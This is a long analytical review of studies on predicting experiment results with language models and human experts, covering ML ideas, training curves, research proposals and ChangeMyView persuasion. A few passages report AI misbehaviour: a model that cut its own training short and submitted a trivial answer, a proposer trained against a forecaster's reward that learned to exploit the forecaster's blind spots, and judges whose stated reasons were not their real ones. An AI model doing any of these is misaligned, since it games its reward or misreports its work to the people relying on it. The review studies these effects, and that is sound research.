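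Forecasting an idea's result makes sense only if different programmers would get similar results from it. Bansal and colleagues checked this on three competitions by having Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implement its own ideas and the other's. In 58 of 66 cases the two results were within 0.25σ of each other, and in 25 they were identical. The large differences came from vague ideas, such as adding unspecified outside data, and from runs that went wrong. In one kind of failure, a model set its own time limit, stopped training early and submitted a trivial answer.

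They also tested whether models favour their own work (self-preference). For each idea, they measured how far the forecast from the model that wrote it was above that model's own fitted line, then compared this with the same gap for the other four models. This controls for the quality of the idea and each model's general optimism. Models were more optimistic about their own ideas by only 0.01σ on average (95% interval −0.06σ to 0.08σ), which rules out a large bias for the three models that wrote ideas. The finding may not apply to ordinary quality ratings, which, unlike forecasts, don't predict a measured result.

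### What an R² of 0.49 is worth when choosing

A developer with ten ideas and time to run one wants to know how good the top-ranked idea will be. Bansal and colleagues say that, under a simple model, it delivers on average √R² of the best idea's gain. For Opus 5.5 that is √0.49, or 70%. The argument takes five steps:

1. Express the forecasts and the actual gains in standard deviations from their averages. Assume that both follow a bell curve and that a straight line relates them. Then gain = r × forecast + luck, where r is the correlation (√R²) and luck averages zero whatever the forecast.
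2. Call the average value of the highest of n draws from a bell curve m. For ten draws, m is about 1.54.
3. The developer picks the idea with the highest forecast, which is m on average. Its luck averages zero, so its expected gain is r × m, or 0.7 × 1.54 = 1.08.
4. The actual gains follow the same bell curve, so the idea that is really the best gains m on average, or 1.54.
5. Divide the first gain by the second. The m cancels, which leaves r, or 0.70.

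The number of ideas therefore doesn't matter, and neither does the size of the forecasts, since shrinking them all equally leaves the ranking unchanged. By the same calculation, choosing ideas by the forecasts of Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra would achieve a little over 60% of the best idea's gain, compared with about 42% for GLM-5.3 and 36% for Kimi K3.

The formula's assumptions are generous. Most of the actual changes are close to zero and a few are very large, so they don't follow a bell curve. The formula also treats the ideas as independent, but four variations on the same trick would not be. The R² comes from eight competitions pooled, whereas a developer chooses among changes to one program. With GPT-6 Astra's R² of 0.02 on leaves, the formula gives 14%.

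The formula also measures gains relative to the average idea, not the current score. If the average idea makes the score worse by 0.5σ, the chosen idea improves the score by 0.58σ and the best one by 1.04σ, so the developer gets 56% of the available improvement.

Including ideas requested as ways to worsen the score widens the range of outcomes, which probably raises R². Bansal and colleagues don't report R² separately for the half meant to improve it. If forecasts for that half were 70% as spread out as forecasts for the full set, the correlation would fall from 0.70 to about 0.57, and R² to 0.32, according to the range-restriction formula applied earlier to skill files.

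### How much of the error is luck

Two runs of the same program can give different scores because training usually involves random choices, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. No judge can predict this difference. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea once, so they don't know the highest R² a judge could reach. The close agreement between implementers suggests that chance accounts for little of the unexplained half of the variance. This is weak evidence, because both versions make the same random choices if the code fixes them in advance, as the dog-breed program does.

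*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the limit by repeating experiments. The benchmark tests how well models design a series of machine-learning experiments while a separate agent does the coding. Its prediction test used 1,173 experiments from 120 of these series, on four tasks. For each experiment, the model read the task, the experiment's description, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the series, then forecast the score.

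They divided each forecast's error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the series. If scores had been changing by an average of 0.04 and a forecast was off by 0.03, the scaled error would be 0.75. They capped each scaled error at 2 so that a few very inaccurate forecasts couldn't dominate the average.

To find the noise floor, they ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each with fresh random choices. If three runs of one experiment scored 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74, a judge that knew the true average, 0.72, would still be off by 0.013 on average. A judge that knew the true average for every experiment would have an average scaled error of 0.211 across the tasks.

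Using the series' last score as the prediction gave an error of 0.608, and using its best score so far gave 0.561. Models have closed about half the gap between the 0.608 baseline and the noise floor, which puts their error near 0.41. Measured from the 0.561 baseline, they have closed a little over 40%. The floor doesn't account for the chance that the coding agent might implement the same description differently each time, so the true limit is higher and the models are somewhat closer to it than these figures suggest.

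Errors have fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, assuming progress follows a particular S-shaped curve.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained one maths model 21 times without changing anything, and its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.59 percentage points. If modified versions vary as much, even a perfect forecaster would miss by about 0.47 points on average. The best forecasts in the study missed by 0.91 points.

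### Adding records of past experiments

Wang and colleagues mainly tested how much it helps a judge to see the results of earlier experiments. They collected 2,653 records from nine set-ups, each with its own starting model, training recipe and measure of success. Most involved training small language models from scratch. Each record contains a change and the gain it produced. Claude Opus 5 forecast the gain from new changes, with or without records in its prompt.

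Two standard statistical methods received the same records. The nearest-neighbour method forecasts the typical gain of the most similar past changes, and ridge regression fits a weighted sum of a change's features. The table gives average rank correlations between forecast and actual gains:

| Forecaster | Records from the same set-up | Records from other set-ups only |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.36 |
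| Ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5, no records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The two columns cover different groups of five set-ups, so only comparisons within a column are fair. When the records came from the same set-up, simple statistical methods did slightly better than a strong model given no data, and the model given the records did much better than either. When the records came from other set-ups, the statistical methods did badly, but the records still raised the model's score by 0.10. That gain was clearly above zero in three of the five set-ups.

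One case shows the difference. Muon is an optimiser, a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. Changes involving Muon had mostly helped in other set-ups, so the nearest-neighbour method forecast that a variant of it would improve the score by 0.018 in a set-up called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made the score worse by 0.036. Opus 5, which read the description of the set-up without any records, forecast that the score would worsen by 0.035. Past results are useful only to a forecaster that can tell from the description of a set-up whether they apply to it.

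In one set-up, Wang and colleagues compared records with other ways of improving forecasts. Thirteen models had correlations from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them. Increasing Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to maximum raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort raised it to 0.89.

Records help less when the task is to choose among candidates. Wang and colleagues had each method pick 3 of 16 candidate changes and measured how far the best pick fell short of the best candidate. In the set-ups where the records came from elsewhere, random picks fell short by 0.0111 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Opus 5's picks fell short by 0.0025 without records and 0.0012 with them. Reading the candidates without records therefore removed 77% of the shortfall from random choice, and adding records removed another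 12%.

The last improvement, 0.0013, is about a quarter of the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same model. Each candidate ran once, so which one counts as best is partly luck. The records probably help, but halving the shortfall is less impressive than it sounds.

Scoring all 16 candidates by forecast cost about $6, while running a typical experiment cost about $127. But producing the records took more than 170,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, and a laboratory would need to have done that computing already.

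### Training a predictor on past runs

A laboratory with enough records can also train a model on them. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the logs of 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 Kaggle competitions. The trained model reads a program, the installed software, a summary of the data and the time limit, then predicts what the program will print, including any error message and the final score. More than half of the logged programs crashed, so much of the task is predicting how a program will fail.

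They tested the model on 1,700 new programs for the same competitions:

| Method | Printed output matched | Score within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted without records | 41.1% | 18.6% |
| Median score of past programs for the competition | – | 55.2% |
| Result of the most similar past program | 28.0% | 55.6% |
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 78.1% |

For scores, about three fifths of the trained model's lead over DeepSeek comes from knowing what programs in each competition usually score. Being within 5% also says little about ranking, since programs that score 0.95 and 0.97 are within 5% of each other. The printed output is better evidence of real skill, because copying a similar program's output rarely worked. (A language model decided whether outputs matched, and it agreed with human labels on 97% of 120 test cases.)

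The model's lead over DeepSeek fell from 37 percentage points to 11 on three competitions that Ko and colleagues left out of training. It matched the output of 53.3% of programs there, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek.

The remaining errors depend mostly on how much can be determined from a program's text. The model recognised all syntax errors, which are visible in the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, matching only 46% of their outputs, because running time depends on the size of the data and the speed of the machine.

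The model's forecasts were right more often when its confidence was high. The model first outputs the type of error it expects, or none, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to that answer. Ko and colleagues had an agent rely on confident forecasts and run the program otherwise, with a few exceptions. This cut the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40% without a clear loss in the agent's final results.

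Predictors trained on past runs can do worse when outcomes are noisier. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters the first fifth of a real training run, with its settings, description and code, and asked them to forecast the rest. These predictions were therefore made after the experiment had started. The study's skill score is 0 for a forecast no better than repeating the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast.

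On loss curves, which usually fall smoothly as a model learns, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65. A curve-fitting program that ignored the text scored 0.62, so the models gained little from reading it. On the much noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter scored 0.13. Without the description and code, Opus 5 scored only 0.33.

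Zhao and colleagues then trained small open models on up to 8,727 public runs. The best of these matched the strongest general models on loss curves, scoring 0.73 on pretraining and 0.71 on fine-tuning. On reward curves, none of them beat repeating the last value, and more training data made their predictions worse. One model's score fell from −0.08 to −0.64 when its training data grew from 918 runs to 8,727. Much of the added data came from pretraining, which may have taught the model to expect every curve to be smooth. A version trained later scored 0.22 on reward curves in a separate development set, so the failure may be fixable.

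Another trained predictor did much better when it had seen nearly the same experiment in training. It scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same sweep (a batch of runs that vary a few settings) and 0.28 when it did not. A general model can get part of this benefit without training. Adding three related past runs to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt cut its error in predicting loss curves by 39% when they were chosen from a database of 1,726 runs, but by only about 10% when the database had 17.

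GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed by a described code change. The change took effect only after the part of the training curve they were shown, so they had to infer its effect from the description. But all 36 pairs test the same change, which froze part of the model early in training, with different settings and random choices, so this is closer to one correct forecast than to 36. GPT-5.6 Sol also got the size of the effect about right, predicting that the change would make the result worse by 0.098 when the measured difference was 0.116.

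No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. Shortly before a failure, the best models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about 73% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, general models, trained predictors and curve fitters all caught fewer than half of the failures.

### When the proposals adapt to the predictor

In all of these tests, nobody wrote the ideas to get a favorable forecast from the predictor. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, instead trained one model to propose improvements to small language models, using another model's forecasts as the reward. The forecaster, GPT-6 Sol, had 100 records of real experiments in its prompt.

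Early in training, the forecaster picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end, with the same 100 records, it was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. Training had steered the proposals towards ideas that the forecaster overrated. For example, it predicted that an optimiser change would help Nanochat, but the change did harm. The share of Nanochat proposals using that change rose from 30% to 79%.

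In a second version, Lin and colleagues paused training several times, ran some of the forecaster's highest-rated proposals and added the results to its records. Accuracy then stayed at 61% or above, and the share of proposals using the bad optimiser change fell to 8%. The two versions produced different proposals, which could explain part of the gap in accuracy. But when they scored the same proposals with both sets of records, accuracy was still higher with the updated records (61%) than with the old ones (46%).

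The choice of which proposals to run also mattered. With 200 real experiments in total, the final model's proposals gained an average of 0.017 bits per byte when the extra experiments tested the proposals the forecaster rated highest, and 0.011 when they tested proposals picked at random. Testing the highest-rated proposals reveals which ideas the forecaster overrates before training can reinforce them.

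## Research proposals reviewed before and after they were carried out

Human experts, like language models, can misjudge work when they only read it. Experts who read research proposals scored a language model's ideas higher than other researchers' ideas, and that lead disappeared once people had run the experiments. Some language models have since done better than a panel of experts at a related task, choosing the better of two ideas, but only after training on past results.

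### Forty-three projects

The proposals came from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), for which Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, to write one proposal each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others on the same seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving accuracy in maths. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting a model. Then 79 experts scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from a person.

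The same three researchers later had some of these ideas tested and reported the results in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). They recruited other researchers, asked which topics each one preferred, and assigned each a random idea from those topics. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished, 24 with an idea from the model and 19 with one from a person. The 43 finishers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a four-page paper. They could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project received four or five reviews.

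| Average score (1–10) | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Effectiveness is the closest of these to a measured outcome. Before the experiments, reviewers guessed how well a method would work. Afterwards, they scored its results on a scale where 3 means mostly no better than existing methods, 5 means mixed results and 8 means clear, consistent improvement. The later score is still an expert's judgment, so it is less objective than a pass-or-fail test.

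Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures after the projects were carried out. The human ideas' final lead is not significant on any measure when each idea counts once. It is significant on every measure except novelty when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore shows that the model's ideas lost their early lead, but does not establish whether the human ideas were better.

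### How well early scores predicted later ones

A reviewer might overrate all of a model's ideas and still rank them correctly. Si and colleagues checked this by correlating early and late scores within each group:

| Measure | Model's ideas (24) | Human ideas (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

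These numbers are rough because there were so few ideas. A correlation of 0.17 across 24 ideas is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54, and even the −0.32 for excitement could be chance. But the results give no evidence that the early scores were much use for choosing which idea to pursue.

Part of the reason is that the experts barely agreed with each other. In the 2024 study, Si, Yang and Hashimoto split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed 56.1% of the time on which of the two quarters an idea belonged in, where chance is 50%. Reviewers of finished conference papers reach 66% to 72% on the same measure. Scores that depend this much on who reads the proposal can't correlate strongly with any other measure.

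On the same proposals, the best of five language-model judges agreed with the experts' ranking 53.3% of the time and the worst 43.3%. Better agreement would not have helped much in predicting how the proposals turned out, because a judge that matched the experts perfectly would have shared their preference for the model's ideas.

### Other explanations for the drop

One possible explanation is regression to the mean. If a group's first scores are high partly by luck, its next scores will tend to be lower even if nothing else changes. The 24 model ideas started high, averaging 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the model's ideas in the 2024 study. The 19 human ideas started low, averaging 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas in that study.

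Using the averages from the whole study as the "before" scores removes this luck. On effectiveness, the model's ideas then lose about 1.4 points and the human ideas 0.3, which reduces the difference between the two losses from 1.83 points to about 1.1. Regression to the mean could explain roughly 40% of the original difference. It explains very little on novelty, where the 24 ideas had started close to the study-wide average.

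The reviewers also judged different material the second time, a finished paper and its code. If experts are simply harsher on papers than on proposals, both groups of ideas should have scored lower. The human ideas did lose 0.63 points on the overall score, which may reflect some extra harshness, but they held steady on the other three measures.

The change of material could still have affected the two groups differently. The model's proposals were about 30% longer than the human ones, but human researchers wrote up all the projects, so the model's ideas would have lost any advantage they had gained from the model's presentation. This would help explain why their novelty scores fell by a full point, since running an experiment does not make an idea less original. More related work had appeared by the second review, but that was true for both groups. If the model's presentation did raise the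 first scores, it misled the first reviewers, which supports the main finding.

Poor execution is a less likely explanation for the drop in the model's scores. Reviewers gave projects based on the model's ideas and those based on human ideas almost the same score for faithfulness to the original idea (6.42 and 6.48), and the same score for code quality. Researchers made about three changes to each project, all to details of the experiments. In six of the model's projects, they replaced a planned evaluation by people with an automatic one, which could have weakened the paper, but excluding those six makes the drop slightly larger. Researchers spent less time on the model's ideas, 94 hours compared with 113, which may account for a little of the drop.

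### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Comments from the first round help explain what went wrong. Reviewers often scored a proposal on the assumption that the method would work. One wrote that the idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. A reviewer of another idea wrote that everything depended on the experimental results. The form required a score even though these reviewers knew they couldn't tell whether the method would work.

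In the second round, nearly every reviewer discussed the results. An idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks got a low overall score because it did little better than simply asking the model to be empathetic. Reviewers also raised problems that had hardly come up before:

- The experiments for Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting compared it with only the simplest alternatives.
- Adaptive Contextual Pruning needed a lot of computing.
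- Temporal Bias Decay Simulation used different measures from earlier work, so nobody could compare the results.

Some of these faults were probably visible in the proposals. A reader can check whether a plan includes strong baselines, the existing methods that a new one has to beat. One of the model's proposals relied on a dataset that does not exist, according to the researcher who carried out the proposal, and a search would have shown this. Other faults appear only when the experiment is run. For example, whether an elaborate prompt works better than a plain one depends on how a particular model responds to it.

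The model's proposal for Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting included a study in which native speakers of several languages would rate the output, and this was a major reason for its high excitement score. The study was too expensive, so the researcher used a language-model judge instead. A later reviewer complained that without human ratings it was hard to know whether the output had improved. In the 2024 reviews, the overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and only 0.10 with feasibility, so including work that was too expensive to carry out did little to lower a proposal's score.

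### Choosing the better of two ideas

When a reader chooses between two ideas with the same goal, how strictly they score doesn't affect the choice. Choosing also requires less than the numerical forecasts of single experiments in the previous section. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a large test of such choices from conference papers. A typical question is which of two described methods for getting a model to ignore its safety rules succeeds more often.

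Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, so the researchers are more likely to have tested them under the same conditions. Each pair is compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner is the idea that did better on most of them. A language model wrote the descriptions of the ideas, leaving out the results, and student annotators checked the test pairs. There are 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing.

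To guard against position bias, the judge sees each pair of ideas in both orders, and its answer counts as correct only if it picks the right idea both times. A judge with no ability to tell which idea is right would average 25% if it guessed separately each time and 50% if it picked the same idea in both orders.

GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a search tool that found and summarised related papers. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, which is true only if the model rarely changed its answer when the order of a pair was reversed. If it changed its answer on 30% of pairs, for example, it would have been right on about three quarters of the rest.

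Training on past outcomes, using only the pairs and the winners, raised GPT-4.1's score to 77%. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the model to write out its reasoning first, using its own earlier explanations that had led to correct answers, it scored 48%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 45% to 54% with the same pairs and winners, so the method seems to depend on the model already having a good deal of knowledge about the field.

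### Experts on the same pairs

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 NLP researchers and gave them 45 of the pairs, in five topics that matched their backgrounds. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each:

| Who chose | Correct (of 45) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert in each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with search | 29 | 64.4% |

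The second row overstates the experts' ability, because Wen and colleagues picked the best experts by their results on these same pairs. The scoring rule also favours the experts, since they answered once and the model had to be right in both orders. The model beat the majority by seven pairs, but the sample is only 45 pairs, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

The stronger finding is that the experts' majority vote was no better than a coin toss. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a major conference. But five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. As with the proposals, the experts had little shared sense of which ideas would work.

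### Could the models have known the answers?

A model trained on a paper may have memorized which idea won. Wen and colleagues therefore required each test pair to include at least one idea from after June 1, 2024, GPT-4.1's training cut-off, and limited the search tool to papers from before that date.

Papers usually report that their new method beats the old ones, so a judge could do well by picking whichever idea seems newer. Wen and colleagues compared the judge's accuracy on pairs where the newer idea won and pairs where it lost, and found it was similar. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea also made little difference. They then had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas, and tested 289 of them. On average, the judge was right on 81.3% of pairs where the shortcut favoured the winner and 68.5% where it favoured the loser. Surface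 features probably helped the judge, but they can't account for most of its success.

In the cleanest test, Wen and colleagues used 35 unpublished ideas from the 2024 study, about half of them from the model, that researchers had since carried out. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea, so these are probably mostly the same projects that Si and colleagues had experts review. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. The trained judge was right on 21 of them, or 63.6%.

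Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues also don't report what share of the new ideas beat their baselines. If most failed, a judge could score well by always choosing the baseline. The result is encouraging, given how little the experts' early scores predicted, but it does not establish that the judge can pick out good new ideas.

### A smaller model trained on leaderboards

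Later work repeated the gain from training with a much smaller model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their results on a benchmark. They trained Qwen3-8B and scored it by the same both-orders rule:

| Judge | Main test | Newer ideas from other fields |
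|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on winners | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, best version trained to reason | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 46.0% |

The untrained model scored 20.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing afresh in each order, so the order of the ideas must have decided many of its answers. Learning to give the same answer in both orders would alone have raised its score to about 50%, so only the remaining 27 points of improvement require knowledge of which ideas work.

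The trained model was right on 71% of the pairs of ideas with the smallest gap between them and about 85% of the others, as one would expect from a judge that responds to real differences. GPT-5 did not show this pattern and did slightly worse on the pairs with the largest gaps.

Memory is harder to rule out in the main test because the ideas were already public and often well known. The newer set contains 705 pairs from leaderboards outside NLP, with results published in 2024 or later, and no judge reached 50% on it. This doesn't prove that the main test scores came from memory, because the fields were different and the newer set includes pairs with almost identical results, which the main test left out. But a laboratory using such a judge on future ideas should expect accuracy closer to that on the newer set than on the main test.

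Mule and colleagues also tried their models on a test set from Wen and colleagues. Their best model scored 67.5%, and they compare this with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without training. The small model's score is still below the 77% that the trained GPT-4.1 scored on Wen and colleagues' own test.

Judges trained to explain their choices did not always give useful explanations. One version, rewarded only for correct answers, stopped giving reasons partway through training. Another often said it chose an idea because it was "more recent", though the descriptions contained no dates. Both still scored over 70% on the main test, so a judge's accuracy is no evidence that its stated reasons are the real ones.

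### What untrained judges prefer

Judges without this training seem to share some of the first reviewers' tastes. *HindSight* (2026) compares judges' ratings of model-written ideas with the research that people later published. The ideas rated most novel tended to have less impact, and were often ambitious and broadly worded. Ideas based closely on existing papers looked modest but anticipated later research. This measure favours ideas that follow current trends, so it could undervalue an original one.

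Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, gave a judge 26 pairs of research ideas. One idea in each pair was the version researchers had carried out, and the other was a model's quick, untested rewrite of an earlier draft. The judge rated the researchers' version more novel by 19 pairs to 3. It rated the rewrite more likely to be effective by 13 to 10, and more feasible by 16 to 8.

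Without running the rewrites, nobody can say which ideas were more effective, so Li and Chen go too far in treating these preferences for the rewrite as a failure of the judge. Their other observation is more worrying, because it shows that a vague proposal can do better than a precise one when the judge checks for similar work. Giving the judge a search tool reduced the researchers' lead on novelty to 13 pairs against 9. The search found work similar to the researchers' specific claims, while some of the rewrites made claims too general to match anything.

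### Knowing which outcomes are predictable

Human experts may be better than models at recognizing which results they can predict. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well both could predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. On 405 questions, the models were right 14% to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%. The experts also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They were right on 80% of the questions they rated most predictable and on only 5% of those they rated least predictable. The models' accuracy did not vary with their own ratings in this way.

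An expert who is right 20% of the time overall can still be useful if people ask only about the predictable cases. At that overall rate, at most a quarter of the answers could have come from a group with 80% accuracy, so there can't have been many predictable cases. The reviewers in the first round of the proposal study could not skip the cases they found unpredictable. Some wrote that the outcome was impossible to predict, but the averages still included their guesses.

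Models can do better on narrower questions. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models read a verified analysis of the data and then chose the better of two machine-learning solutions. They chose correctly in only 61.5% of 18,438 pairs, but their confidence was a good guide to when they were right. An agent that used these predictions to decide which solutions to run reached its final results six times as fast.

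## Arguments judged for their power to persuade

Whether an argument changes someone's mind depends on the reader as well as the text. A judge is given the argument but usually little information about the reader. Language models are poor at predicting how a particular reader will respond, but much better at predicting the average response of a large group.

### How ChangeMyView records a changed mind

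On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster responds to it with a delta (Δ). The delta is useful to researchers because it comes from the person the argument was meant to persuade. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct outcomes of this kind from proxies, such as how persuasive readers think a text is.

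Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used deltas to test eight models. They collected replies that had earned a delta without further discussion, and paired each with a randomly chosen reply to the same post that had not earned one. This gave 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts. Using replies to the same post prevents a judge from doing well just by recognising posters who are easy to persuade.

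Each model received the post and one reply at a time. In the main test, it took the role of the poster and judged whether the reply had changed the poster's view. Kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies.

Exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement is 50% however often a judge predicts a delta. Accuracy is therefore 0.5 + κ/2, and GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.178 corresponds to an accuracy of 58.9%.

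The models differed much more in how easily they accepted replies than in how well they told good ones from bad. The published error rates imply these figures for two of them:

| Judge and role | Successful replies accepted | Unsuccessful replies accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, as the poster | 38% | 27% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the poster | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as an observer | 24% | 17% | 6 |

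The last row comes from a second test, in which the model predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer. All eight models accepted fewer replies in this role. For Gemini, the change cut acceptance by about 60 points but hardly affected the gap. A campaign that used such a judge to estimate how many people a message would persuade could therefore get very different estimates depending on the prompt.

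Unstable verdicts don't explain the low accuracy. Chen, Chen and Li ran the main test three times, and seven of the eight models gave mostly the same verdicts each time. The eighth, MiniMax-M2.5, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 58.5% of replies.

The models also agreed with each other more than with the posters, with kappa between pairs of models ranging from 0.19 to 0.55. Chen, Chen and Li conclude that models share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's. They may be right, but the study has no human baseline, because nobody asked human readers to predict the deltas. Two people could easily disagree about whether the same reply had changed their minds, so a kappa of 0.178 might be close to the best that any outsider could do from the text.

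### What posters and models respond to

Chen, Chen and Li fitted one statistical model to the posters' decisions and another to the language models' verdicts to find out which features of a reply were associated with success. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of the feature were more likely to succeed, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely to.

| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
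|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Different vocabulary from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |

Posters and models both favoured longer replies with links. They differed most clearly on how much of the post's vocabulary a reply shared, a rough measure of whether it raised something new. Posters were more often persuaded by replies that shared fewer words with the post, while models preferred replies that shared more.

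Two other differences that Chen, Chen and Li describe between models and people are weaker than they seem. The odds ratios for formatting are almost the same for both groups. Chen, Chen and Li report that formatting sways models in particular because only the models' result was statistically significant, but the models' analysis had eight times as many verdicts, which makes a small effect easier to detect. Their data also can't fairly test their claim that long posts made models much harder to persuade than people. They paired replies so that every post has as many successful replies as unsuccessful ones, so the post's length can't, on its own, predict which replies earned a delta.

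GPT-5.1 also classified each reply by whether it appealed to reason, emotion or credibility. Of the replies that appealed only to emotion, 41.7% persuaded the poster, but the models accepted 24.3% on average. There were only about 60 such replies, 1% of the total, so the 41.7% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. The models accepted 65.9% of the replies that combined all three appeals, more than the 57.1% that persuaded posters.

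### A judge that had read the reaction

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a far better result on ChangeMyView discussions. DeepSeek-V3.2, the judge, read conversations between posters and people who disagreed with them, and gave each three scores from 1 to 9. The score for persuasive effect separated successful conversations from unsuccessful ones with an AUC of 96.0% (chance is 50%).

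| What the judge scored | AUC |
|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, from the whole conversation | 96.0% |
| Quality of the arguments, from the whole conversation | 76.6% |
| Fit to the poster, from the whole conversation | 75.0% |
| Persuasive effect, with the poster's last turn simulated from a profile | 66.9% |
| Persuasive effect, with the last turn simulated without a profile | 60.5% |

The 96.0% score measures how well the judge recognises persuasion after it has happened, not how well it predicts it. The judge was instructed to analyse the poster's own responses, and a poster who has just been persuaded often says so. This ability is useful for labelling old conversations but doesn't help in choosing what to say.

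The poster's reaction could have influenced the scores for quality and fit, so they are not pure forecasts either. The judge was told not to base them mainly on whether the poster gave way, but it read the whole conversation before giving all three scores in one answer.

The last two rows are closer to a forecast, because the judge can't see the poster's actual reaction. Han, Du and colleagues removed the poster's final turn, had a model write a replacement, and had the judge score the result. Without a profile of the poster, the AUC fell to 60.5%. For a judge that only answers yes or no, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. That average was 58.9% for GPT-5.5 in the other study, so the two results are close.

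Even without the final turn, this test was probably easier than Chen, Chen and Li's, which used only a post and a single reply. The simulated poster could read the earlier part of the conversation, where the real poster might already have been wavering. Han, Du and colleagues also don't describe pairing successful and unsuccessful conversations from the same thread, so differences between posters may have helped their judge.

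A profile of the poster, which a language model wrote from the topics they usually discussed and statistics about their writing style, raised the AUC by 6.4 points. The gain suggests that a judge needs to know about the reader as well as the argument, although the paper gives no margin of error.

### Replies that persuaded without earning a delta

A reply without a delta didn't necessarily fail, because the poster may have changed their mind without marking it. Chen, Chen and Li acknowledge that replies that persuaded the poster only after more discussion can also be counted as unsuccessful. A delta is also a crude measure, since it can mark anything from a partial concession to a complete change of mind.

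Some arithmetic shows how much missing deltas could matter. Suppose that a share q of the unmarked replies really did persuade the poster, and that the judge accepts these as often as it accepts the marked ones. Then

measured gap = (1 − q) × true gap

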